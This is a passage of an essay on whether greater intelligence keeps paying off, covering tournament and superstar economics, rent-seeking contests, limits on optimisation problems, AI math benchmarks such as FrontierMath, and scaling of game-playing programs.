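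Weaker players can also combine against a stronger one. Suppose three people must divide $100 by majority vote. However clever one of them is, the other two can vote to take $50 each and leave that person with nothing. The minimax theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to two-player games. But the clever player can offer one of the others $60 to change sides, and the player who is then left out can make a better offer. Any division can be overturned by a new offer, so the result may depend on who bargains best, and that could well be the most intelligent player.

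The most informative experiment would put people with AI helpers against an AI acting alone and vary how much less capable the helpers were than that AI. If teams with slightly weaker helpers did about as well as the AI, its greater intelligence would give it little advantage. If they lost almost every time, people would need helpers about as capable as the opposing AI to compete. Even the first result would not mean that more thinking had stopped being useful, because the people would have kept up by adding their helpers' thinking to their own.

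## The view that contests reward rank: tournaments, superstars and wasteful races

A contest can give a large reward for a small improvement in thinking even if only the winner benefits. This happens when the reward is *positional*, meaning that it depends on rank among rivals and not on absolute performance. An insurance company might promote whoever sells the most policies. A salesperson who sells 101 policies while a colleague sells 100 gets the promotion, and would get the same promotion for selling 200. On commission, the same person would earn only 1% more than the colleague for selling 101 policies, and twice as much for selling 200.

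Whether anyone else benefits depends on what the rivals do to get ahead. Salespeople who compete for a promotion sell more insurance, while companies that compete for a licence by lobbying may produce nothing.

### Promotions as prizes

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, worked out how much effort people would put into winning a promotion. In their model two workers compete, and each one's output is

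q = μ + ε

where μ is what the worker contributes through skill and effort, and ε is luck, which is zero on average. The worker chooses μ at a cost C(μ), and each further unit costs more than the last. Lazear and Rosen have in mind skills that people build up early in their careers, so μ can stand for learning to think better as well as for hard work. The worker with the higher output receives W₁ and the other receives W₂, whatever the margin.

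The first worker wins if μ₁ − μ₂, the lead in effort, is larger than ε₂ − ε₁, the other worker's lead in luck. One more unit of effort turns a defeat into a victory only if the difference in luck happens to fall within that unit. The chance of this is roughly g(μ₁ − μ₂), where g is the probability density of the difference in luck. On average the extra unit therefore earns the prize gap, W₁ − W₂, times that density, and the worker keeps adding effort until the next unit would cost more than it earns. If the two workers have the same costs, they choose the same effort, so μ₁ − μ₂ is zero and

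C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0)

where C′(μ) is the cost of the last unit.

Suppose the prize gap is $10,000 and each worker's luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 units. Then g(0) is about 0.028, so one more unit of output raises the chance of promotion by 2.8 percentage points and is worth $282. If the standard deviation doubles to 20 units, the same extra output is worth only $141. The workers then put in less effort unless the company doubles the prize gap.

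But the contest still requires some luck. If luck hardly mattered, the slightest extra effort would decide the result, and the workers would keep outdoing each other until one was better off giving up. The other could then relax, which would give the first a reason to compete again. Lazear and Rosen point out that no steady level of effort exists in that case.

If both workers work equally hard, each still has a 50% chance of promotion, the same as if both had taken it easy, but the company has more output to sell. Lazear and Rosen show that with the right gap between the prizes, each worker adds effort until the burden of one more unit equals its value to the company, as would also happen if the company paid for each unit produced. They use this to explain why a vice-president's salary might triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills do not. The president's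 salary is a prize that has encouraged all the vice-presidents to work harder for years.

Lazear and Rosen show that a company can get the same effort without making workers compete, by offering a suitable bonus to everyone who passes a suitable fixed target. But ranking people has practical advantages. It is often easier to see which of two managers did better than to measure what each produced, and a recession that hurts both equally does not affect the comparison.

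All this assumes that the workers are evenly matched. As with Elo ratings, a small improvement is worth less when they are unevenly matched. If one worker has a lead as large as the typical difference in luck, an extra unit of effort is worth only 61% as much to either of them as it would be in an even match, and if the lead is twice as large, only 14%. Lazear and Rosen also find that when a company can't tell able workers from less able ones and pairs them at random, one group will usually invest too much in its skills and the other too little. The workers won't sort themselves into separate contests, because everyone would prefer to join the one with the best workers and the highest prizes. If the company knows who is more able, it can solve the problem with handicaps.

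### Do golfers play better for larger prizes?

Golf is a good place to test the theory because the scores and the prize for each rank are public. Ehrenberg and Bognanno (1990), in *Do Tournaments Have Incentive Effects?*, studied 39 events on the 1984 men's PGA tour in the United States. The winner of an event took 18% of the prize money, the runner-up 10.8% and the third-place player 6.8%. In an event with $500,000 in prizes, finishing second instead of third was worth $20,000, while finishing 22nd instead of 23rd was worth about $500. Taking one fewer stroke could therefore be worth forty times as much to a player near the top as to one in the middle of the field.

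Ehrenberg and Bognanno controlled for the difficulty of the course, the weather, each player's ability and the quality of the other players. They found that players took an average of 1.1 fewer strokes over the four rounds for every additional $100,000 of total prize money. Prize money made almost no difference in the first two rounds. They suggest that players concentrate well enough at the start whatever the prize, but need a stronger incentive to keep concentrating when they are tired.

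They also looked at the final round separately, comparing players by how much more money they could win by moving up. Players whose potential gain was one standard deviation above the average scored 1.0 to 1.7 strokes better on most measures. This was true only of players who had already secured entry to the next year's events. The rest also had to qualify, so the prizes in a single event were a poorer guide to what they stood to gain.

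The results are less certain than these figures suggest. Players at the same event share its conditions, so 39 events provide less independent evidence than thousands of individual scores would. When Ehrenberg and Bognanno averaged the scores within each event, the estimated effect of prize money was about the same size but only borderline statistically significant. The final-round result depends on a correction, because a player's position before the last round results from how well everyone has been playing. Without that correction, many of the estimates changed sign. However, *The Incentive Effects of Tournaments Revisited* (1990), their analysis of the 1987 European tour, supports the main finding.

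The evidence on unequal contests is more mixed. Where the American data show a clear effect, players tended to score worse against stronger fields, as the theory predicts if they try less hard when they have less hope of winning. But stronger players may also choose events that are difficult in ways the data don't record. Ehrenberg and Bognanno describe an experiment by Bull, Schotter and Weigelt (1987) with 225 paid students, in which those for whom effort was more expensive tried harder than the theory predicted, so people who are behind may not give up as readily as the model assumes.

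These studies support the idea that people respond to rewards for rank, mainly by showing that people try harder when such rewards are offered. They provide less evidence about what a player would gain from being more skilled.

### Superstars

The prize for being the best singer or surgeon can arise without anyone setting it, simply because customers choose the one they think is best. Rosen, one of the two economists behind the promotion model, analysed this in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). According to Adler's summary in *Stardom and Talent* (2005), Rosen held that superstars are more talented than less successful artists, but that the differences in success are far greater than the differences in talent.

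One reason is that several mediocre performances are a poor substitute for a very good one. Someone who needs a heart operation can't get the same result from three less careful operations, and will pay much more for a slightly better surgeon. The other reason is that some work is easy to copy. A surgeon can treat only a few patients a day, but a singer can sell a recording to a million people with little more effort than it takes to sell it to a thousand.

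Earnings are the price multiplied by the number of customers, and talent can raise both. Suppose a singer is good enough to charge 2% more than a rival. She earns 2% more if both fill concert halls of the same size, but 104% more if recordings also bring her twice as many listeners as the rival. Economists call such earnings *convex* in talent, meaning that each further step in talent adds more to earnings than the step before.

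This is consistent with the Elo formula, in which each extra point is worth less as a player's lead grows, because that formula describes a contest with one opponent. A singer who improves can win listeners from more and more rivals. Once she has nearly all the listeners, she too gains little by extending her lead.

Her earnings can far exceed what listeners gain from her talent. Suppose a million people each value her recording at $10.00 and her rival's at $9.80, and both recordings cost $5. Everyone buys hers, so she earns $5 million and her rival earns nothing. If she had never recorded it, they would have bought her rival's instead. Her rival would have earned the $5 million, and the listeners would have lost only 20 cents' worth of enjoyment each, or $200,000 in total.

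Price competition could change this. If copies cost almost nothing to make and the rival cut the price nearly to zero, she could charge only about 20 cents. She would then earn $200,000, which is what her extra talent is worth to the listeners. A large reward for a small lead is therefore not always taken from someone else.

### Small differences between chief executives

Chief executives may earn superstar pay because their decisions affect very large companies. In *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), Gabaix and Landier assume that a better executive raises a company's value by a certain percentage, which is worth more money at a larger company. Large companies can therefore outbid smaller ones for the best executives. Gabaix and Landier use actual pay and company values to estimate how much executives differ in talent.

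They consider the 250th-largest American company, which was worth about $25 billion. Replacing its chief executive, ranked 250th in talent, with the best in the country for a year at no extra cost would raise its value by only 0.016%, or $4 million. Yet in the model the best executive earns over 500% more than the 250th. At a company worth $250 billion, the same 0.016% would be $40 million, so a small difference in talent can justify a large difference in pay.

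The exact percentage depends on the model, but there is a simple reason to think it is small. Suppose a company worth $25 billion would have to pay a better executive $25 million a year more than its present one. Hiring that executive would be worthwhile if it raised the company's value by more than 0.1%, or $25 million. If the company doesn't, it probably expects a smaller gain.

However, the estimate measures only the talent that companies can recognise. Gabaix and Landier say that true differences are surely greater, because boards judge executives from noisy records of past performance. The estimate also compares people who have all reached the top of their profession, so it is a poor guide to what a much more capable agent could do in the same job. Other research that Gabaix and Landier cite found large differences in management at medium-sized companies, where competition for executives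 may be weaker.

In their model, the extra pay roughly matches the value that the better executive adds, as with the singer who could charge only 20 cents. Shareholders gain from the better decisions but pay for them in salary. The executive profits greatly from a small advantage, and the economy gains about as much as that advantage is worth, without other executives having to lose.

### Spending that cancels out

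The outcome is worse when rivals spend money only to improve their chances of winning. In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock described two people who bid for a political favour, such as a licence that lets only one company serve a city. Each loses the money spent, whoever gets the favour. If the companies spend x and y on lobbying and the licence is worth V, the first company's chance of winning is

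x / (x + y)

and its average profit is V × x / (x + y) − x. A formula like this, which turns rivals' efforts or resources into their chances of winning, is a *contest success function*. It is the Bradley–Terry formula with spending in place of strength.

The first company should keep spending until another dollar adds only $1 to its average winnings, which happens when V × y / (x + y)² = 1. If the companies are identical, they spend the same amount, so x = y and each spends V/4.

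For a licence worth $100 million, each company therefore spends $25 million. Spending $26 million instead would raise its chance of winning from 50% to just under 51%, which would add about $980,000 to its expected winnings but cost another $1 million. Together the companies spend half the value of the prize, yet each has the same 50% chance it would have had if both had spent one dollar. With n identical rivals, total spending is V × (n − 1)/n, so three would spend two thirds of the prize and ten would spend 90% of it.

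Economists call the share of the prize that rivals spend in this way *rent dissipation*, where "rent" means income that comes from holding a privilege rather than from producing anything. *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests* (Dickson and colleagues, 2022) notes a known difficulty called the Tullock paradox, in which actual spending may be far below the value of the prize. How well the formula predicts spending depends on how closely it matches the contest.

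In this model, better thinking can make each dollar more effective. Suppose one company's lobbyists are so persuasive that each dollar it spends counts as much as *a* dollars from its rival. By the same steps, both companies still spend equal amounts, but less than before because the result is more predictable. The table gives the results for a prize of $100 million.

| Effectiveness of each dollar, compared with the rival's (a) | Each company spends | Stronger company's average profit | Weaker company's average profit |
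|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25.0 million | $25.0 million | $25.0 million |
| 1.1 | $24.9 million | $27.4 million | $22.7 million |
| 2 | $22.2 million | $44.4 million | $11.1 million |
| 10 | $8.3 million | $82.6 million | $0.8 million |

A company that becomes 10% more effective than an equal rival gains about $2.4 million, and the rival loses about $2.3 million. The improvement is worth paying for, but the two companies together gain only about $0.1 million, because they spend slightly less on lobbying. If the rival then makes the same improvement, each company is back at $25 million, minus what it paid for the improvement.

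When one company has a very large lead (a = 10), the companies together spend only $16.5 million of the $100 million, so an unequal contest wastes less than an equal one. A dominant rival may hurt the other competitors but still save everyone much pointless spending.

### When the slightest lead decides everything

Tullock's formula makes chances rise gradually with spending. A more general version raises each side's spending to a power r, so that the first side's chance is xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ). Two equal rivals for a prize V then each spend rV/4. Together they spend a quarter of the prize if r is 0.5, and all of it if r is 2. If r is above 2, no steady level of spending is worthwhile for both, much as in a promotion contest with too little luck.

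A race between traders to react to the same news comes close to this extreme. Suppose a share's price rises on one exchange, and another exchange takes a few thousandths of a second to catch up. The first trader to reach the second exchange can buy at the old price and sell at once for a profit. A trader who arrives a moment later gets nothing, however good their analysis.

Suppose these opportunities are worth $10 million a year and two equally fast firms split them evenly. Each can rent a faster connection for $4 million a year. If only one firm rents it, that firm gets all the opportunities and makes $6 million, while the other makes nothing. If both rent it, they split the opportunities again and make $1 million each. Each firm makes more by renting whatever the other does, although both would make more if neither did, at $5 million each. When a still faster connection becomes available,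 they face the same choice.

People who hold the share for years gain almost nothing if its price is correct a thousandth of a second sooner. The exchange's rules create most of the value of that thousandth of a second, and different rules could remove it. If the exchange collected orders for a tenth of a second and then executed them together at one price, arriving slightly earlier would seldom matter. Traders would have to compete by offering better prices, and the profit from acting on outdated prices would shrink.

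Other contests are much less sensitive to small amounts of spending. Under Tullock's formula, a company that spends nothing is certain to lose to one that spends a dollar, so the rivals can never both stay out. Under the Elo formula, two players who have to buy rating points at a fixed price can both choose to spend nothing. Ten more points against an equal opponent raise the expected score by 1.4 percentage points, so in a contest for $100 they are worth $1.40. If they cost $2, neither player has a reason to buy them.

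### Races with useful by-products

Competitive spending isn't all wasted if it also produces something people want. A lobbying campaign may produce nothing useful, but two drug companies racing for a patent may discover a treatment sooner or learn things that help other researchers. Suppose the patent is worth $100 million and the companies spend $25 million each, as in Tullock's contest. If each dollar of research brings patients and other scientists 60 cents in benefits, those benefits offset $30 million of the $50 million spent. Society gains from the race if the benefits are more than a dollar for each dollar spent.

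It matters who receives these benefits. Suppose instead that each dollar of research, by either company, adds 50 cents to the value of the patent itself. This makes the patent more attractive, so each company spends $50 million, and the patent ends up worth $150 million. After paying for the research, the two companies have $50 million left between them, the same amount as when the research had no by-products, because competition led them to spend all the extra value on extra research.

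The promotion contest avoids this problem because the employer chooses the prizes. In Lazear and Rosen's model, the employer avoids making the gap between prizes too large, because workers would then work harder than the extra output justifies, and a competing company could attract them with a smaller gap. In a race for a patent or a faster trading connection, there may be nobody who can adjust the prize this way.

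By-products therefore weaken the claim that positional contests are wasteful, but they don't refute it. Whether a particular race is worth having depends on how its by-products compare with what the same people could have produced elsewhere. For example, a brilliant mathematician who helps a trading firm react slightly faster might otherwise have helped develop a drug.

### Pay that reflects bargaining power or luck

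A high reward may also have little to do with being better. On what economists call the "skimming" view, chief executives use their influence over company boards to get paid more than their work is worth. If so, Gabaix and Landier are wrong to infer talent from pay, because some of the pay reflects bargaining power.

Some evidence supports Gabaix and Landier. American chief executives' pay rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003, and so did the value of large companies. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat found in *CEO Pay and Firm Size* that the two continued to move together. Company values fell by 17% between 2007 and 2009, and executive pay fell by 28%. Over the next two years, company values rose by 19% and pay by 22%. Gabaix and Landier also found that a large weakening of shareholders' control over a company, two standard deviations on a standard index, went with only 11.4% more pay. They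 admit that the index is a rough measure, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

Their theory does not explain why executive pay hardly changed between 1936 and 1970, which they call a puzzle. They also calculate that a few careless boards can have a large effect. If 10% of companies decided to pay twice as much as others of the same size, competition for executives would double pay everywhere. If 10% wanted to pay half as much, average pay would fall by only 9%. A company might therefore pay its chief executive a very large sum because other companies are overpaying theirs, even if no executive has become more talented.

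Luck can have a similar effect. In Lazear and Rosen's model, the two workers are equally skilled and make the same effort, so chance alone decides which of them is promoted. The difference between their salaries does not reflect any difference in ability, even though the prospect of the higher salary made both of them work harder.

Adler notes that economists disagree about how talent and success are related in the arts. One possibility is that many listeners like to hear the singers their friends are discussing. If two singers are equally good, the one who happens to attract a few more listeners at first is more likely to attract the next ones, and may end up with nearly all of them. A slightly better singer who arrived later might not catch up, because listeners who switched would give up both their favourite singer and their conversations with friends about that singer.

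## Whether fixed problems stop rewarding better thinking

The argument that rivals keep intelligence valuable assumes that problems posed by nature eventually stop rewarding it, as when an engineer can no longer improve a bridge. This is true of some problems, but others have kept rewarding better thinkers for as long as anyone has worked on them.

### Problems with little left to gain

For the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of towns, researchers can put an upper limit on how much is left to gain. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* lists the record routes through 1,904,711 places around the world. Yuichi Nagata found the shortest so far, 7,515,756 km, in October 2025. Nobody knows the length of the shortest possible route, but a computation in 2007 proved that it is at least 7,512,218 km, so Nagata's route is at most 3,538 km, or 0.0471%,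 too long.

| Date of the tour | Excess over the 2007 lower bound |
|---|---|
| June 2003 | 6,207 km |
| September 2003 | 5,067 km |
| November 2008 | 3,729 km |
| October 2011 | 3,560 km |
| February 2021 | 3,537.69 km |
| October 2025 | 3,537.64 km |

(Gwern gives 2007 as the date of a tour within 0.05% of the best. That is the date of the lower bound, and the first of these record tours to come so close to it dates from November 2008.)

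The shortest known tour became almost 2,500 km shorter between June 2003 and November 2008, and less than 200 km shorter in the next 17 years. If a truck costs a dollar a kilometre to run, Nagata's improvement of 44 metres saves four cents on a tour that costs $7.5 million.

Whether a problem stops rewarding better thinking depends on the solver's goal as well as on the problem. A mathematician who wants to prove which tour is the shortest still has much to gain from better thinking about the travelling salesman problem, since Gwern puts the largest instance anyone has solved exactly at 85,900 cities.

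Engineers who design error-correcting codes know exactly where their gains will end. Suppose a noisy line flips each bit, each 0 or 1, with probability p. The sender can add extra bits that help the receiver spot and correct the errors, but these leave less room for the message. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that if the errors are to become as rare as one likes, the message can take up at most a share

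C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

of the bits. If the line flips 11% of them, C is one half. Sending every bit three times and taking a majority vote does worse on both counts, because the message then takes up only a third of the bits and the receiver still gets about 3% of it wrong. Modern codes come close to Shannon's limit. If a code reaches 0.48 on a line where the limit is 0.50, the most brilliant successor can carry only about 4% more. Anyone who wants a larger gain has to make the line less noisy.

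Imperfect measurements limit how far ahead forecasters can predict the weather. In the earlier example, where errors double every two days, halving the starting error makes a forecast useful for only two days longer. If imperfect measurements and an imperfect model of the atmosphere each cause half of that error, a perfect model would add those two days. After that, further thought about the atmosphere would not improve forecasts until someone installed better instruments. An AI model that learns from past weather has the same limit, because its forecasts start from the same measurements.

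Gwern recommends changing the problem as one way around such limits. A warehouse robot with poor vision can find its way if somebody paints white lines on the floor, and a farmer who can't predict the rain can irrigate. A clever agent that has gained all it can from one problem may still gain a great deal by finding another.

### Harder problems take the place of solved ones

In 14 months, AI went from solving almost none of a set of hard mathematics problems to solving almost all of them. The problems are Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Tier 4 started in July 2025 with 50 problems. Most came from professors and postdoctoral researchers, who turned a few weeks of their own research into a question whose answer a computer could check. The best score was then about 5%, and Epoch wrote that AI might not solve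 some of the problems for decades. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier model, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated.

The two scores come from slightly different sets of problems. After OpenAI noticed more errors than expected, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven, which left 43. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and has had access to more than half of the Tier 4 problems and their solutions, which could have helped its models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives no sign that access helped an earlier OpenAI model, which solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The sets were too small for that difference to mean much.

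The Elo formula gives an idea of how little further gains in ability can now raise scores on Tier 4. If the problem set is treated as an opponent whose rating never rises, going from 5% to 97.6% takes about 1,150 rating points. Another 100 points would add only one percentage point to Astra's score.

Epoch AI already had a harder set of problems, chosen by Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs a website listing the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom picked the 68 he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved two of the 68, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours for each problem, and that four other models solved none.

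Epoch also gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, but the returns to more thinking by the same model fell sharply. Astra ended up with five solutions for a total of over $220,000. Including failed attempts, the first two had cost about $10,000 each, and the next three cost more than $65,000 each.

Yet Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of this came from a better model and how much from more computing without knowing what the company spent on each problem. The original score may also have been too low. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) warn in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. The proof of an earlier AI result on an Erdős problem took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics and 1.2 million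 lines of Lean.

Some gains may come from asking the right question. According to Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, two already available models also proved one of the ten results that OpenAI had announced for Astra. Some open problems were apparently already within reach of less capable models.

People who test AI have been replacing solved problems with harder ones for years. In Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, OpenAI's chief research officer remembers jumping up and down when a model scored 55% on a test of simple sums. Children aged nine to twelve had scored 60% on the same test. Five years later, First Proof (2026), a project that sets research problems for AI, reported that the best system had solved nine out of ten. The project will set a new batch in January 2027.

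The problems got harder because people chose harder ones, not because nature responded to better models. People will keep doing this only while the answers are worth something to them. A testing institute wants a harder test as soon as models pass the old one, but a delivery company with a nearly perfect route doesn't want a harder route to plan. It may instead ask its planners where to build the next depot, and that answer might be worth more than the last improvement to the route, or much less.

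The value of a slightly better thinker therefore depends on how many unsolved problems are just out of reach and what their solutions are worth. If the next improvement in AI would bring a hundred problems within reach, each worth $1 million, it is worth $100 million, even if better thinking adds nothing on thousands of easier problems. Solving one problem can also bring others within reach. Quanta Magazine describes a recent result whose techniques helped solve other important problems within days. Better thinking can therefore remain valuable without a rival, as long as there are still worthwhile problems to solve.

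### When experiments and data run short

Mathematics suits AI unusually well. Answers are right or wrong, so models can learn from their mistakes, and a mathematician doesn't need a laboratory. In most other sciences, even better thinkers have to wait for the results of experiments or observations.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in 2024 that people should discuss the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the way that economists discuss the marginal returns to labour or land. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes his example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from hiring more pilots when it has run out of planes. Intelligence may be like the pilots. padrian2s, in *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists five things that Amodei thinks could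 run short or get in the way:

- Experiments take time.
- Some questions need data that nobody has yet collected.
- Some systems are too complex to predict well.
- People may resist a change, or the work may need their involvement.
- Physical laws set limits that no one can get around.

Amodei calls it implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He says he can think of hundreds of scientific and social problems on which a large group of very clever people would greatly speed up progress, especially if they could direct work in the real world as well as analyse it. He expects the returns to vary by field.

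A drug might take ten years to develop, with four spent on thinking and six on experiments and trials. If the thinking became instantaneous, the project would still take six years. But a cleverer team might also need fewer experiments. If it picked the right compound first instead of third, it would avoid two rounds of failed trials. The benefit of better thinking therefore depends on how far it can replace scarce laboratory work, and this differs greatly between two simple models. In both, I is the amount of good thinking and L is the amount of laboratory work, and each equals 1 today. In the first model, research output is I^0.3 × L^0.7, the same form as in the earlier example of two companies that compete with analysis and capital. In the second, output is 2IL / (I + L). The table shows output in each model as thinking improves and laboratory work stays the same.

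| Thinking (I) | Output, first model | Output, second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 1.998 |

In the first model, every tenfold improvement doubles output. In the second, output can never exceed twice its starting level unless the laboratory grows. Output is almost the same in both models after the first tenfold improvement, so large early gains from AI are poor evidence about which model is right and whether the gains will continue.

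Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* concludes from Amodei's argument that a very intelligent AI would not simply know the recipe for a room-temperature superconductor, because intelligence is a way of searching for answers. Better thinking can shorten the search by ruling out bad recipes, but someone still has to make and test the promising ones. If each test takes a week and only one can run at a time, even a superb guesser who needs 50 tests will take about a year. The searcher could then speed up the work by adding a second furnace and running two tests at once.

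Money for computing can run short in mathematics too. In First Proof's October test, Astra on its own solved seven of the ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a system built around Astra, solved nine for $1,888. First Proof warns that access to computing could become a barrier to basic research. If it does, a university department might get more new theorems from a larger computing budget than from a slightly better model.

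### Learning from chance and from an opponent

Theorists have used a simple learning game to compare nature with an opponent. In each of T rounds, a gambler picks one of two slot machines. The chosen machine pays $1 or nothing, and the gambler never finds out what the other would have paid. The gambler's *regret* is what the machine that turned out better would have paid over all T rounds, minus what the gambler won.

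Suppose a gambler plays T rounds, choosing each time between a machine that always has a 60% chance of paying $1 and one that always has a 50% chance. With a good strategy, regret, the expected winnings lost by not always playing the better machine, grows only in proportion to log T. The gambler has to try both machines to learn which is better, and each try of the worse one costs 10 cents on average. The chance of confusing the two falls exponentially with the number of tries. Since a mistake could cost money in every remaining round, the gambler wants to bring that chance down to about 1/T, which takes a number of tries proportional to log T.

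If an opponent decides what each machine pays in every round, no strategy can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than √T, but a gambler who chooses partly at random can achieve that rate. The table leaves out constants, which depend on the details of the game.

| Rounds (T) | log T | √T | √T per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 14 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

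Even the best possible learner can't avoid the √T loss in the worst case, so this result doesn't prove that an opponent goes on rewarding intelligence long after nature has stopped. In matching pennies, for example, if Boris tosses his coin in each of 10,000 rounds, Anna breaks even on average whatever she does. Afterwards, one side will have come up more often, and she would have won about $80 on average by showing that side every time. That $80 is her regret, and she couldn't have reduced it by thinking harder.

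Regret per round also shrinks towards zero against an opponent, as the last column shows. And regret can grow like √T even without an opponent who adapts. In 10,000 rounds, a gambler can barely tell apart two machines with fixed chances of 50% and 51%. Playing the worse machine half the time costs $50, which is comparable to √T. Regret against fixed machines grows like log T only if the difference between them stays the same as the game gets longer.

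Regret can also fail to measure what an intelligent player gains from an opponent, because it compares the player only with someone who makes the same choice every time. If Boris alternates between heads and tails, always showing heads breaks even. If Anna spots the pattern, she can win every round until he changes it. How long that takes depends on Boris, and the formulas for regret don't account for it.

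### Ranking programs that play alone

Researchers can make a fixed task look like a contest by ranking the solvers. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, did this with programs that learn by trial and error. Each program played alone in Starpilot, a game about shooting down spaceships, or Craftax, where the player fights enemies and looks for the way into a dungeon. They tested all the programs for a game on the same 1,024 versions of it and treated each version as a match between every pair of programs. The program with the higher score won, and equal scores counted as a draw. They then fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the results to give each program a rating, with zero set as the rating of a program that acted at random.

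The ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing used in training. Each tenfold increase added about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, enough to beat the previous program in nearly 80% of matches. The trend in ratings also predicted the results of larger training runs better than the trend in average game scores did. But in the largest runs, both ratings were about 80 points below the forecast. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase added only about 120 points, which could be due to chance or the start of a slowdown.

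The Craftax program from the largest run scored 54.0% on the game's own scale, compared with 20.6% for the best earlier published result, and still had plenty of room to improve. A player usually has to defeat at least eight enemies on each level to open the way to the next, deeper one. A single fixed game can thus contain a long series of progressively harder tasks, which a program may take a long time to exhaust.

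These programs were not opponents in the usual sense, because none could make the game harder for another. Their ratings showed which program was better but not how much the improvement was worth, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. If the two best world tours competed in this way, Nagata's would win every match because it is 44 metres shorter. Its rating would show an overwhelming lead, even though the trucking company would save only four cents by using it.

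As with the bridge contract, the four cents would matter if a customer hired whichever company had the shortest route. Planners would then have a reason to search for the next 44 metres until two companies found the shortest possible route, after which those companies would always tie.

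## Whether stronger play keeps winning more games

Board game players can also run out of ways to improve. Researchers can observe players approaching that limit because they can train hundreds of programs of different strengths and, in some games, compare them with a perfect player.

### Hex on larger and larger boards

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones chose it because a larger board makes the game harder without changing the rules. He trained about 200 programs on boards from three by three to nine by nine, using AlphaZero's method, in which a program learns by playing against itself. Their neural networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 copies of the programs at different stages of training and had them play about 700 million games, 1,024 between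 each pair of copies trained for the same board.

The results followed the same pattern on every board. With very little computing, the programs played no better than at random. Beyond a certain amount, the best rating rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training, until the programs matched perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by about seven.

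Searching more during the game also made a program stronger. A program with ten times as much training could play equally well with about a fifteenth as much search.

Jones found that, on the rising part of the curve, a program with twice as much computing as its opponent won about two thirds of the games. He noticed that a much simpler contest gives the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing, and the highest number wins. If Anna draws 200 numbers and Boris draws 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so Anna wins two times in three. If she draws x numbers and he draws y, her chance of winning is x / (x + y), which is Tullock's formula for the lobbying contest. Jones suggests that Hex may work in a similar way, with each program choosing from a pool of strategies as large as its computing allows, but he adds that the resemblance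 may be a coincidence.

The measured slope is in fact a little steeper than this. Every 400 rating points multiply strength by ten, so 500 points for each tenfold increase in computing means that strength grows as computing to the power 500/400, or 1.25. The chance of winning is then

x^1.25 / (x^1.25 + y^1.25)

which is 70% for a player with twice the computing. The difference matters more when the lead is large. A player with a hundredth of its opponent's computing would win one game in 101 if the contest were like drawing random numbers, but only one in 317 with the exponent of 1.25.

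### Connect Four, Pentago and two games that went wrong

Neumann and Gros found the same kind of steady rise in Connect Four and in Pentago, where players try to line up five pieces and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. But added computing raised skill less in these games than in Hex.

| Contest | Exponent | Rating points per tenfold increase in computing | Expected score with twice the computing |
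|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing random numbers | 1 | 400 | 67% |
| Hex | 1.25 | 500 | 70% |
| Connect Four | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
| Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
| Oware | 0.37 | 148 | 56% |

Connect Four and Pentago have the same exponent, even though a player has at most 7 possible moves in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago. Neumann and Gros don't know why computing helps so much more in Hex. The reason may be the game itself, or that Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider. Programs playing the single-player games Starpilot and Craftax gained about as much from each tenfold increase as those playing Connect Four, so a steady rise in ratings doesn't require an opponent who adapts.

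In Connect Four, the programs' ratings kept rising until they were within ten points of a perfect solver's. In Pentago, the ratings stopped rising close to that of a program that took its early moves from a four-terabyte database of perfect play.

In Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, ratings rose with the size of the network and then fell, so the largest networks lost to medium-sized ones. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports the same fall in checkers. Oware programs trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so these programs still had room to improve.

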